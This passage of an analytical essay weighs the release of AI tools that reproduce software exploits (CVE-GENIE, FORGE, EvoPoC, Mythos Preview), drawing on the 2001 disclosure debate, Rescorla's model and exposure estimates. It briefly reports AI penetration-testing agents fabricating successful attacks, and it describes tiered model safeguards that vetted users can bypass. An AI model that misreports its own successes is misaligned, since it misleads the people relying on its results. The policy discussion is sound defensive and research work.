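Of the possible benefits to defenders, data for research has the best evidence. Shaikh avoided assembling his own test cases by taking them all from CVE-GENIE's set, although he used them to build another reproduction tool. Security researchers need better data. Ullah and colleagues cite a finding that about half the labels in Devign, an older collection of vulnerable code, are wrong. A script that demonstrates each flaw would catch many of these mistakes.

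DeFiScreener suggests that some of this benefit does not require exploits. Its library records which functions thieves attacked and how those functions were connected, and Cao and colleagues took the causes of the attacks from public reports. They could have built the library from correct explanations of the attacks alone. An assessor should therefore ask whether each defensive use needs the working exploit or only the knowledge gained by making it.

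### When a reproduction is wrong

A false reproduction usually harms a defender more than an attacker. The attacker learns that the code doesn't work when he tries it on a target and nothing happens. A maintainer who tests a patch against the same code also sees nothing happen, and may conclude that the patch works.

Careful checking reduces the problem but adds to the cost. Ullah and colleagues tested CVE-GENIE on 15 flaws without its reviewing models and recorded a 47 per cent increase in false reproductions. This presumably means that seven of the 15 results were false, since the other eight were genuine. Shaikh checked 91 of FORGE's graded attacks and found clear evidence for the grade in 84 of them (92.3 per cent). Of the other seven, six were borderline and one was probably wrong.

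In its live run, TxRay misidentified the cause of the Truebit theft and of a smaller one, even though it completed a PoC for both. An expert gave the correct explanation of the smaller theft 4 hours and 40 minutes later. An operator who trusted TxRay during that time could have left the real flaw open, as could someone who believed the first accounts of the Balancer theft. The operator also could not easily have told these two answers from the 17 correct ones, so the time an expert needs to check the result should be subtracted from the tool's lead.

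CVE-GENIE and FORGE often fail to reproduce an exploit because they cannot build the affected software, and Shaikh warns that a failed reproduction does not mean attackers cannot use the flaw.

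## Weighing the arguments for and against release

There is too little evidence about what attackers and defenders gain to settle whether a developer should publish a reproduction tool. Developers must still decide, and most of the arguments they use are older than AI agents. Many date from 2001, when several damaging computer worms led Microsoft to ask researchers to stop publishing exploits.

### The dispute over "information anarchy"

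*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) accused the security community of helping people write five worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft team that handles vulnerability reports, pointed out that all five used flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that in some cases the exploit code and even the file names were the same. The copying shows where the worm writers got their methods, but not that they would have failed without them. Culp accepted that some worm writers were clever enough to manage alone, but he complained that published exploits let "even relative novices" do it too.

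People who published exploits said they were informing administrators, persuading users to install fixes, and putting pressure on software makers. Culp rejected all three claims. He wrote that an administrator needs the fix but doesn't have to know how the flaw works, just as nobody has to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. Some fixes had been available for as much as a year before the worms struck, but few people had installed them, so the published exploits had evidently not persuaded many users. He also argued that if openness about flaws always led to attacks, software makers would find other ways to protect their customers.

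Culp still wanted researchers to announce which products were affected, what an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. But he thought it better not to build a testing tool if its developers could not limit it to legitimate administrators. By that rule, nobody should have built CVE-GENIE, since anyone can run its published code.

Culp's essay angered many researchers. He had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Levy (2001) replied that Culp had "entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. *'White Hat' Hackers Threaten Information Anarchy* (Webster, 2001) reported that one researcher had called on others to flood software makers with bug reports, to show how much could have stayed underground.

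Bruce Schneier, the founder of a security company, described the danger from a software flaw as a curve that rises as more people learn of the flaw and falls as users install the fix (*Crypto-Gram*, 2001). He called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Both sides of the disclosure debate wanted to make it smaller, but they disagreed about how. Schneier defended full disclosure, publishing the details of a flaw for everyone. Under the older system, researchers told only the software maker or CERT/CC, which published nothing until a fix was ready. Software makers therefore had little reason to hurry, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

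Schneier thought published details of a vulnerability had to include demonstration code, because software makers tended to dismiss anything less as theoretical. But he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. Once such a program exists, people with no skill can use it and copy it for free, so he estimated that the danger rises "by orders of magnitude".

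A reproduction tool falls on both sides of Schneier's line. It produces the demonstration code that he wanted researchers to publish, but it also lets people produce that code without understanding the flaw. His best argument for disclosure, that it puts pressure on software makers, carries little weight here because all the flaws in CVE-GENIE's published data already have a public patch. Pressure would matter more where a fix is missing or incomplete.

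### Tools that testers and attackers share

Schneier admitted that his line was hard to draw for tools. People had vilified the programmer Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, which searched networks for weaknesses, yet by 2001 companies were selling similar programs as ordinary security products. L0phtCrack began as a hacker's program for breaking weak passwords, and its makers later sold it to administrators as a way to find them. Schneier wrote that the difference was sometimes "merely marketing". When in doubt, he preferred to get information to the people who needed it, even if criminals got it too.

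Metasploit, a free framework for writing and running exploits that HD Moore released in 2003, raised the same problem more acutely. Critics could apply Schneier's objection that it let people without the necessary skill carry out attacks. Supporters replied that breaking into a client's network with a real exploit proves that the network is vulnerable, which a scanner's list of old software cannot do, and that criminals had their own exploits anyway. Rapid7 bought the project in 2009, and security testers now use it routinely.

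Metasploit's history is a weak precedent for releasing a reproduction tool. The security profession came to accept a public collection of exploits, but nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without it. Somebody also has to write each Metasploit module, and the maintainers can delay or refuse it, whereas the developers of a reproduction tool can't control which flaws people try it on once it is public.

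### Rescorla's calculation

Culp and Schneier both assumed that finding and fixing flaws makes people safer. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) tested that assumption with a simple model in which a researcher has found a flaw that nobody else knows about and can either report it or keep quiet.

If she reports it, the fix and the description come out together, and attackers start on the machines that have not installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_public. If she keeps quiet, there may be no cost at all, because nobody may ever find the flaw again. But with probability p an attacker finds it, exploits it in secret at a cost of C_private, and is eventually noticed. The flaw then becomes public and the cost C_public follows as well. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if:

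p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

If the secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as the public ones, reporting the flaw is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80 per cent. Rescorla deliberately favoured disclosure by assuming that only attackers, not other researchers, would rediscover the flaw.

To estimate p, the chance that someone else would find the same flaw, he used a public database of flaws to see whether people found fewer new ones in a program as it aged. A clear decline would suggest that researchers were using up the supply, and so that any given flaw was likely to be rediscovered. He found only weak evidence of a decline. The estimate most favorable to disclosure was that half of a program's flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline. In that case, p would be close to zero and reporting flaws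 would do more harm than good.

Even with a slow decline, keeping quiet postpones the harm, and most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. Rescorla used his simplest model, discounted future losses by 3 to 12 per cent a year, and calculated that reporting would be worthwhile only if a period of secret attacks raised total losses by at least 12 to 52 per cent. He thought that unlikely, because attacks tend to reveal the flaw. He also warned that the data was poor and limited his conclusion to routine flaws of known types.

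One objection to Rescorla's model, raised in a mailing-list discussion also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was that it underestimates secret attacks. A worm that exploited an unknown flaw could do more damage than Code Red did, because no one would have a fix or know what to switch off. In the same discussion, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security told Rescorla that the real benefit comes when researchers learn from their mistakes and find general solutions. The model omits this benefit, which is also the best-supported benefit of CVE-GENIE's data.

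Rescorla's model needs changing before it can be applied to exploit reproduction, because the flaw is already public. The uncertain event is now whether attackers will write an exploit by themselves. The Firefox and Windows tests show that this has become much more likely for some targets since 2004, which makes withholding an exploit less useful. But the benefit of release is also smaller than in Rescorla's model. Reporting an unknown flaw gives defenders a fix, whereas publishing an exploit for a known flaw helps only defenders who can do more than install the patch.

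Rescorla also cites earlier research by Browne and colleagues on how quickly attackers start exploiting a flaw. They found relatively few break-ins while only a description of the flaw was public, and far more once there were tools to exploit it. The finding supports Culp's side of the argument, though it predates models that can turn a description into an exploit.

### The case for release

The most common argument for release is that attackers already have the means, though whether that is true depends on the attacker and the target. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this argument. It compared 13 open-source systems for automated penetration testing (simulated attacks made with the owner's permission) with two ordinary programming agents given only brief instructions. All 15 ran on the same DeepSeek model, and the two ordinary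 agents outscored most of the specialised systems. An attacker who could set up one of those agents would have gained little from most of the specialised systems.

One task in the study, however, suggests that a collection of working exploits can help an attacker more than the software that produced it. Each system tried twice to exploit a known flaw in web server software. In 17 of the 30 attempts, the system identified the flaw but could not exploit it fully, and only eight attempts succeeded. One system succeeded both times because its developers had included a proof-of-concept exploit for that flaw, and it failed when Peng and colleagues removed its stored material. This is a single task, and stronger models exploited the flaw more reliably without help.

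If general models make a tool redundant for attackers, they also make it less useful to defenders, who can run the same models. A developer who argues that release is harmless because everyone can already do the work should not also promise defenders a large new ability. Both claims can be made more consistently about CVE-GENIE's data, since researchers benefit from sharing one checked set of flaws even if each could have built it.

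A second argument is that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Ullah and colleagues write that they released CVE-GENIE to "level the playing field for defenders". Douglas McKee, a director at Rapid7, argues similarly in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He admits that unskilled attackers benefit from public PoCs, but says capable attackers will write their own exploits anyway. If researchers stop publishing, he argues, only those attackers will know how an attack works, and defenders will face what is "effectively a zero-day".

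That comparison goes too far for a flaw with a patch, because a defender who installs the patch is protected without knowing how the attack works. McKee's argument is stronger when defenders can't install the patch yet. He says security companies can now use AI to turn a PoC into detection rules within seconds. He gives no evidence of how well such rules work, and this evidence is also missing for FORGE's rules. His employer owns Metasploit, which gives the company a commercial interest in public exploits.

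Giving attackers and defenders the same tool would not necessarily help them equally either. McKee himself repeats the saying that attackers need to be right only once, while defenders must be right every time. If that is true, the tool could help attackers more. The best counterargument is that one good detection rule can protect many customers at once, whereas an attacker has to break into each of them. Nobody has established empirically which effect is larger.

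Supporters of release also say that other researchers must be able to check the work. Schneier gives the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in an Intel system for encrypting video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the problem theoretical, and without the details, buyers had to decide whom to trust.

Reproduction tools need checking too, because AI agents sometimes report successes that did not happen. Peng and colleagues found that several of the systems they tested had invented an answer or mistaken other text for the secret that proved a successful attack. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs, which was possible because the systems were open source. But the need to check results doesn't by itself justify public release. Selected reviewers could examine the exploits privately, and most readers could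 learn much from complete tables of results. It is unclear whether enough independent people would check the results without public access.

Finally, secrecy tends to favour large organisations. In 2001, CERT gave software makers 45 days before publishing a flaw but told paying subscribers immediately, and Schneier objected to creating a special group of insiders. Today the strongest models for security work go first to selected partners and approved customers. Whether that is fair is a question of values, but public release would probably correct the imbalance only partly. A small security company or a volunteer maintainer might run CVE-GENIE, but the museum with the old copy of Lantern would not, and it would still depend on its suppliers.

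### The case against release

Opponents of release can argue that attacks may come before fixes reach users. This premise is well supported, since models in Anthropic's tests wrote exploits faster than the usual update schedules would have delivered the fixes. The best reply is that the speed comes mainly from the models. If an attacker already has a fast model, publishing another tool will barely change the date of the first attack. Opponents therefore also have to show that the tool would help people who would otherwise have attacked later or not at all.

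Opponents of release stress that a finished tool reaches people who could not have built one. Schneier's remark about separating skill from ability is the classic statement of this argument, and it fits CVE-GENIE fairly well, since a plain o3 agent could not do the same work. Supporters can answer that users still have to install the software, pay for a model, recognise false results and find a target. These steps would deter some beginners, though nobody has measured how many, and once the code is public, someone else can make it easier to use.

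Systems that nobody ever patches are a harder problem because a new exploit can remain useful against them for years. Attackers could take a long time to develop their own exploit for an obscure product, which weakens the argument that they would have got one eventually. A demonstration may persuade the owner to disconnect the system or protect it in other ways, but the worms Culp cited are evidence against relying on this. Those serious attacks came long after the release of fixes that most users had ignored. Even Schneier opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when they could cause serious harm.

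Developers who wait can still publish later, but they cannot recall a release once people have copied it. How much this matters depends on how the risk changes. Better models could make a published tool much more capable than it was when its developers assessed it, or they could make it obsolete. The inability to recall a release is a good reason to wait when the uncertainty is large and more testing would reduce it, but a poor reason to wait indefinitely, because defenders lose the use of the tool in the meantime and other teams may publish something similar.

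### An estimate with assumed figures

A developer can make a rough estimate of how much a release would add to the danger from one flaw by multiplying three quantities:

added exposure = unpatched systems × days gained by attackers × share of attackers who needed the tool

The result is measured in system-days. One system-day is one system exposed to all interested attackers for one day. All figures in the example below are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

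Ten million people use a browser, and their copies update at a steady rate over the 20 days after a fix. The tool gives all interested attackers an exploit on day 8, but one in ten would otherwise have to wait until day 12, when somebody else publishes one. On average, half the copies are unpatched during those four days, so the added exposure is 5 million copies × 4 days × 0.1, or 2 million system-days.

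Now take 20,000 hospital infusion pumps that will stay in use without an update for another 1,000 days. Again, one attacker in ten needs the tool. Each product has two possible results, depending on whether another exploit appears:

| Case (all figures assumed) | Unpatched systems, on average | Days gained | Share who needed the tool | Added system-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, another exploit after 4 days | 5 million | 4 | 10% | 2 million |
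| Browser, no other exploit | 3 million | 12 | 10% | 3.6 million |
| Pump, another exploit after 4 days | 20,000 | 4 | 10% | 8,000 |
| Pump, no other exploit | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 2 million |

If no other exploit ever appears, the browser's figure less than doubles, because every copy has the fix by day 20. The pumps' figure rises 250-fold, to equal the browser's first result, although there are 500 copies of the browser for every pump.

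The number of days gained can also change whether release is worthwhile. Suppose the published exploit persuades some hospitals to isolate their pumps from the network for the whole 1,000 days. If another exploit was coming in four days anyway, isolating more than eight pumps would make the release worthwhile by this measure. If no other exploit was coming, hospitals would have to isolate more than 2,000. Hospitals might well isolate more than eight pumps but are unlikely to isolate more than 2,000, so a developer would mainly need to find out how likely somebody else was to publish an exploit for the pump. In the browser's first case, finishing the updates about half a day sooner would cancel the added exposure.

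Raising the share of attackers who needed the tool from 10 to 20 per cent would double every result in the table but would not change the comparison between the products. This share is the least certain of the three inputs because no study has measured it.

To estimate harm, an assessor would also have to weight each exposure figure by the chance and consequences of an attack. Attackers can reach a browser through any web page. A pump may sit on an internal network that few of them can enter, but a successful attack on it could injure a patient.

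The estimate covers one flaw in one product, which is enough to decide whether to publish a single exploit. The developer of a general tool would have to add up the estimates for every flaw the tool can exploit. A few neglected products could account for much of the total, even if most of the tool's successes were in software that updates quickly. CVE-GENIE needs public source code, so it probably can't work on many medical devices, but a tool that worked on commercial programs would not have that limit.

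### How papers justify release

Researchers often discuss release in a short ethics section, and many rely on the principle of beneficence from the Menlo Report, 2012 US guidelines for research on computer systems. Under this principle, researchers should increase the likely benefits of their work, reduce the likely harms, and assess both systematically. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that security researchers often reason this way but find harms and benefits hard to determine. Most of those interviewed described ethics mainly as avoiding harm, especially to people, and one said, "There can be harm in what we release."

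In their ethics section on CVE-GENIE, Ullah and colleagues cite the Menlo Report and conclude, "we strongly believe that our system provides more benefits than potential harms". They do not estimate how many attackers or defenders would use the system, or how much it would help the attackers. Limiting the published exploits to patched flaws doesn't stop anyone from downloading the code and trying it on other flaws.

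The failure of the plain o3 agent would have helped with such an estimate, since it is the closest thing in the paper to a measurement of marginal uplift. Ullah and colleagues present it as proof that their design is good and don't mention it in the ethics section. They also don't discuss there the risk of publishing the logs of every run, which they say in the section on costs is partly meant to help others improve open models at reproducing flaws. If that succeeded, attackers could do the same work without depending on OpenAI's models or its rules. Researchers with small budgets would benefit too, but Ullah and colleagues never weigh the two effects against each other.

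*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can attack web applications. It argues that the benefits of release "outweigh potential risks" because researchers and governments need to know what agents can do, similar systems are already public, and the tests run in isolated environments. The paper does not estimate the benefits or the risks.

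Ren and colleagues' third reason describes how they ran the tests, which doesn't limit how other people use the software. Their second reason, a claim about marginal uplift, could be correct, but they support it only by citing three earlier systems and calling their own "a natural progression rather than a novel risk". Every later team could say the same, and many small increases could add up to a large one that no single team had to justify.

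A better defence of *HackWorld*'s release is that all 36 of its tasks came from existing public collections of hacking exercises and already had reference solutions. Publishing them again gives an attacker very little, so the decision to release was probably right.

A more useful ethics section would begin by naming the groups that the release could affect (*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) is a handbook for this step). It would then give a range for each input to the exposure estimate and separate the inputs the researchers had measured from those they had guessed. Ullah and colleagues could have done part of this from their own results by counting how many of the 428 scripts did more than crash a program and how many affected software that updates automatically. Reviewers could then have challenged particular figures or asked for one more experiment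 before the code came out.

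## Choosing what to release and who may use it

A developer who has made such an estimate can decide separately whether to publish, restrict or withhold each part of the tool. CVE-GENIE's developers put everything online, while Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview.

Two DeFi systems fall in between. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents Heimdallr, which checks blockchain programs for flaws before launch. It also worked out how thieves had carried out 17 of 20 recent attacks. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds flaws in such programs and writes exploits for them. It reproduced 85 of 88 past thefts. Both systems have also found previously unknown flaws, so criminals could do more harm with them than with a tool that handles only known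 flaws.

Developers also restrict access to the AI models that run exploit-reproduction tools. OpenAI set out tiers of access in its Daybreak programme in August 2026. For two weeks, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, the parameters people need to run the model themselves.

| Choice, from most open to most closed | Case | What it could prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish code, logs and exploits, for patched flaws only | CVE-GENIE | Attacks on flaws without a fix | Many users have not installed the fix, and the code works on other flaws |
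| Publish code and data, for flaws patched at least three months earlier | CyberGym | Attacks in the first weeks after a fix | Some fixes are incomplete, and some systems never receive them |
| Publish detection rules along with code and exploits | FORGE | Attacks that defenders do not notice | Nobody has tested whether the rules catch attacks |
| Publish a model's weights after a short delay | GLM-5.3 | Attacks before defenders have prepared | Two weeks is shorter than many patch gaps |
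| Publish exploits of past thefts | TxRay, TracExp | Little, since the thieves' method is already on record | Similar programs may still hold money |
| Publish results without the prompts | The 2024 one-day study | Copying of the experiment | Others write their own prompts, and nobody can check the result |
| Give users different access according to tier | OpenAI's Daybreak | Misuse by unknown customers | An approved user may misuse the access or lose control of it |
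| Give copies to vetted users | EvoPoC (planned) | Use by criminals | A copy can leak, and its developer cannot see how people use it |
| Run the tool as a service for vetted users | Heimdallr | Copying, as well as use by criminals | An attacker may pose as a developer |
| Let only invited organisations use a model | Mythos Preview | Attacks before major software makers have fixed their products | Smaller defenders are left out, and other models catch up |

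### Patched flaws only

Ullah and colleagues used only flaws for which the US National Vulnerability Database lists a public patch. They published CVE-GENIE's code and instructions for running it, along with the exploit scripts, the scripts that check them, the AI agents' conversations, and a web application for browsing the results. Using only patched flaws limits which exploits were released, but it does not restrict how others use the code.

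The rule excludes the worst case, a published attack that nobody can stop by updating. How much more it achieves depends on how many users have installed the patches, and the mix of software suggests that many may not have. Web applications, libraries and frameworks account for 78 per cent of the 428 exploits. Unlike most browsers, web applications often have to be updated by an administrator. A patch to a library protects a program's users only after the program's developers adopt the new version and the users update the program.

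Some of the patches were also fairly recent, as the newest flaws in the data were about three months old when the paper first appeared in September 2025. The web application Lunary accounts for 35 of the exploits, so an attacker who found an old enough copy would have several to try.

The rule also applies whether or not an exploit adds anything to what is already public. Ullah and colleagues found no proof-of-concept exploit for 231 of the 428 flaws. They seem to have looked only at the advisories, so others may exist elsewhere, but for many of these flaws CVE-GENIE's script was probably the first working demonstration. Attackers had a reason to study each flaw once it was patched, and the released script saved them that work.

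Ullah and colleagues could have published the 197 exploits for flaws with an existing PoC at once, offered the other 231 to researchers on request, and published a table of results for all 428. The 197 add less to what attackers already have. They still add something because some advisories give the PoC only as a picture or a rough description. Other teams could still have used the full set to test their tools. This approach would have required some administration and been less convenient for unknown researchers.

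### Older patches and incomplete ones

Wang, Shi and colleagues included a flaw in CyberGym only if its maintainers had patched it at least three months earlier. Most of the flaws are much older, since the collection goes back to 2017 and 1,368 of its 1,507 flaws come from a dataset that ends in July 2024. The agents also found new flaws, and the researchers said they would withhold the proofs of concept for these until a patch appeared or a standard disclosure period ended. They made the benchmark's data and code public.

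Three months is long enough for software that updates itself, but it doesn't help the museum's storeroom computer. A patch may also fail to fix the flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues report 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects (their introduction says 17 patches), and one of the flaws was still in the latest version of the software. These patches are only 1.2 per cent of the benchmark, but the agents came across them while trying to do something else, so a deliberate search would probably find more.

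A rule that allows researchers to publish exploits only for patched flaws could fail badly in the first days after a patch, as the PaperCut case shows. PaperCut's flaws would have qualified as patched on 28 August 2026, when the company released the first of two incomplete updates. A researcher who published an exploit that day would have exposed customers who had done everything the company asked.

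Developers can catch some of these cases by running every exploit against the patched and latest versions of the software before releasing it. A better rule would also require evidence that most users have installed the patch, such as a count of exposed servers or the software maker's update figures. Without such evidence, developers should assume that many users have not installed it.

### FORGE's built-in safeguards

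Shaikh released FORGE's code and its results for each flaw under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. He accepts that the results include working exploits and relies on three features to limit misuse. The exploits attack undefended test applications, so they would need adapting for a real target. FORGE's stored knowledge describes general attack patterns rather than the steps for attacking a particular target. Finally, FORGE produces detection rules along with the exploits.

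Having to adapt an example to a new setting is an obstacle, at least for a beginner. It will matter less as general models improve, because they do this kind of work well.

Keeping only general patterns, and not the steps against each target, may be a poor safeguard, because general patterns can help an attacker with many targets. In Shaikh's records, when FORGE moved on to another flaw of the same type, it avoided 95.5 per cent of the exploitation dead ends it had already met. Shaikh has not shown that the stored knowledge caused this. If it did, an attacker might value the store more than any single exploit.

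The detection rules are the most promising of the three safeguards, but Shaikh overstates their coverage. He writes that rules accompany all the exploitation results, yet FORGE generated them for only 380 of the 409 flaws it triggered. A developer who wants to offset the risk of releasing an exploit by including a rule should first show that the rule detects that exploit and a few variations on it.

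### Exploits of past thefts

Wang and colleagues turned TxRay's output into a collection of 196 thefts on nine blockchains. Each entry is a small project with a self-contained exploit and the command that runs it on a private copy of the blockchain. Their paragraph on dual use consists only of the sentence about a double-edged sword.

Su and colleagues gave DeFiHackLabs the 33 missing PoCs they had made with TracExp and earned a $900 bounty, or about $27 per PoC. They present this as evidence of the tool's practical value. Their discussion section covers the tool's limits but not its potential misuse.

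The patched-only rule is hard to apply to thefts. Developers often cannot change a blockchain program after its launch, and the original victim may have little left to lose. A published exploit most threatens projects that run similar programs, such as the 27 built on copies of Balancer's code. A developer could use a tool such as DeFiScreener to look for programs with the same flaw, warn their operators, and publish the exploit once the operators have had a chance to act. If the search finds no similar program that still holds money, the developer has little reason to delay publication.

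Some operators will ignore the warning or be unreachable. The developer could then publish the explanation, which those operators need, and withhold the code for longer. TxRay makes this easy because it produces the explanation and the exploit separately.

### Results without the prompts

Fang and colleagues' AI agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws in 2024. They published their results and a general description of the agent but withheld the prompts, the instructions they had given the AI model. According to Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024), OpenAI had asked them to withhold the prompts to keep criminals from repeating the experiment.

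Fang and colleagues reported a surprising result that was hard to check. sec.today's *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* disputes it and points out that the researchers released neither the prompts nor the agent's code and outputs. Without the outputs, a sceptical reader could not see what the agent had done in any of the 13 successes. The researchers could have answered much of this criticism by letting a few independent reviewers read the outputs in private.

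The protection was also short-lived. Kang, an assistant professor and one of the researchers, told Axios that since most of the tests ended in January 2024, developers had released more advanced models that might be able to do the same tasks. Seventeen months after the study appeared, Ullah and colleagues described a system that reproduced hundreds of flaws, and they published all its code. Prompts are probably the easiest part of a tool to replace, because anyone can write new ones and stronger models need less instruction.

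### Who passes the check

Liang and colleagues intend to give the full EvoPoC system only to vetted security researchers and auditors, who may use it only on programs they have permission to test. Their list of intended users also includes bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, and teams that run DeFi services, but the release conditions mention neither group. Liang and colleagues also do not distribute working exploits for programs in use.

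The most important part of EvoPoC seems to be its structured store of knowledge about past attacks. Without it, the same model produced no successful exploit for any of the 88 thefts. Liang and colleagues could therefore publish most of the code for others to examine and restrict only the store. But they built the store from public audit reports and accounts of thefts, so a determined team could assemble another.

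A person who receives a copy of EvoPoC can run it on any program, with or without permission. The developer would have no record of this unless the software reported back, and a user with the source code could remove the reporting. The developer can therefore guard against misuse only by vetting people before giving them a copy.

A hosted service gives the developer more control. Hu and colleagues keep Heimdallr's code private and offer the tool as a service, which people apply by email to use. In their ethics section, they limit access to "verified developers and auditing firms", though they invite researchers and practitioners generally to apply. They do not explain in the ethics section how they verify applicants or what they record about each use.

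A service of this kind could log who submitted which program, when, and what the tool found. The log would reveal a customer who was checking dozens of unrelated programs that already held other people's money. The service could also ask customers to prove they control a live program, for example by signing a message with its owner's key. This requirement would stop an attacker from submitting a copy of his target's public code as his own. It would also shut out honest bug hunters, who test other people's programs, so they would need a separate arrangement with the owners.

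Customers have reasons to dislike logging. Hu and colleagues criticise rival tools that require developers to send sensitive code to someone else's servers, and they offer customers the option to run Heimdallr locally on open-weight models. This conflicts with their ethics section, where they describe the tool as available only as a service. Running it locally gives customers more privacy but prevents Hu and colleagues from seeing or stopping misuse.

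Heimdallr shows that a restricted tool can still do some good. It found three critical flaws in a DeFi service holding more than $400 million, and the team fixed them before the service's next upgrade went live. For an auditing firm, it found four less serious problems that human reviewers had missed.

The projects that most need help may find it hardest to get access to a restricted tool. Hu and colleagues put the price of a human audit for a medium-sized DeFi project at $70,000 to $150,000, which a new team can seldom afford. Many such teams work under pseudonyms and have no company to vouch for them, so they look much like an attacker who has invented a project to get access. The researchers also complain that many earlier tools are not publicly available, but they decided not to make their own public either.

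### Conditions set by AI developers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. It instead gave access to a group that includes Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike, so that defenders of widely used software would have a head start (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

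The company published a 244-page account of what Mythos Preview could do, the first time it had done this for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Defenders outside the group could therefore learn what to expect, even though they could not use the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that Amazon also began offering the model through its cloud platform on the day of the announcement, as a "gated research preview".

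Organisations needed an invitation to take part. Anthropic started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The named members are mostly very large companies whose products reach billions of people. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, is an exception. A volunteer who maintains a small library could benefit only indirectly, if a member found and reported a flaw in it.

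By September, Anthropic had added a different kind of restriction, under which only the riskiest requests depend on who is asking. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but it refuses high-risk security requests or passes them to another model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers.

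Safeguards based only on the request have trouble with exploit reproduction, because a maintainer testing a patch and an attacker preparing a break-in may ask for exactly the same exploit from the same CVE entry. A filter that sees only the request must refuse both or help both. The best argument for tiered access is that vetting users provides information the request lacks.

OpenAI takes a similar approach with its Daybreak tiers and GPT-6 Cyber. Academic researchers can sometimes qualify for this kind of access. *ExploitGym* ran its main experiments through developers' trusted-access programmes, with the safeguards switched off. This access helps the public learn what the restricted models can do, but it also means that outside researchers need a company's permission to measure how dangerous its product is.

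A company that hosts its own model can link requests to an account, look for suspicious patterns and suspend the customer. It can do none of this once others run the published weights themselves, so Z.ai's two-week delay was its last chance to control who used GLM-5.3. The delay could help defenders who were ready to act at once, but it was shorter than the 19 days for which a Firefox fix is typically public before users receive it. Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox, which began with a version current in mid-September, show that the model was still useful to an attacker well after the delay.

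### What a few months are worth

Restricting access to a system does not stop other people from building one like it. The developers of APE and STING, the two systems from 2023 that imitate thefts, never published their code. By early 2026, TxRay could reproduce more of the same thefts than either of them. A1, an exploit generator from 2025, is also unpublished. Su and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both report better results than A1 on the thefts they tested, although TracExp has an easier task than A1 because it starts from the record of the theft.

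The secrecy also made these comparisons less reliable, even though rivals still caught up. Wang and colleagues could not run APE or STING on recent thefts, so they used old ones that the AI model might have seen in training. Su and colleagues could compare TracExp only with the figures that A1's developers had reported.

Leaks become more likely as the number of users grows. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of its account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 39 per cent for a group of 50 organisations and about 87 per cent for a group of 200. The damage depends on what leaks, because a company can close a stolen account once it notices the theft but cannot recover a stolen copy of the model or tool.

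Restrictions on release and access can work only until open-weight models catch up. Those models trail the best closed models by roughly six months, though Mythos Preview's practical lead may have been shorter. The first Firefox version that GLM-5.3 broke into was the current release a little over five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A tool that depends more on its developer's skill than on the model may keep its lead longer.

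Even so, a few months can matter more than they seem to. Suppose a tool's advantage over freely available models shrinks steadily to nothing over six months, and attackers would use it equally often throughout. If the developer waits before releasing it, the share of the added harm that remains is:

remaining harm = (1 − months waited ÷ 6)²

Delaying release by three months removes three quarters of the harm, because the tool would have helped attackers most during that period. A two-week delay removes only about 15 per cent. If the tool keeps its advantage indefinitely, as it might with obscure products that nobody else studies, a delay mostly postpones the harm.

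Delaying a tool's release for everyone denies defenders the same months of use as attackers and reduces the benefit to both. It is therefore a poor choice when defenders urgently need the tool. Gated access can work better because vetted defenders get the tool early while most attackers wait. The gain depends on how those defenders use the time. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws by the day it was announced, but finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a fix and the users install it.

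It is too early to say whether Project Glasswing's head start was long enough. GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox and failed against Chrome, whose maker, Google, takes part in the project. However, Chrome was already a difficult target before April, and the experiment does not show that the project is why GLM-5.3 failed there.

The case for restricting CVE-GENIE's code is now weak, because an attacker who can run a general agent has a good substitute. The case is stronger for individual exploits that have no earlier public version and affect software that people update slowly. A new tool that could reproduce flaws in commercial products or medical devices should begin as a service for a small group of vetted users. Its developer could admit more people as evidence comes in.

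### When to narrow a release

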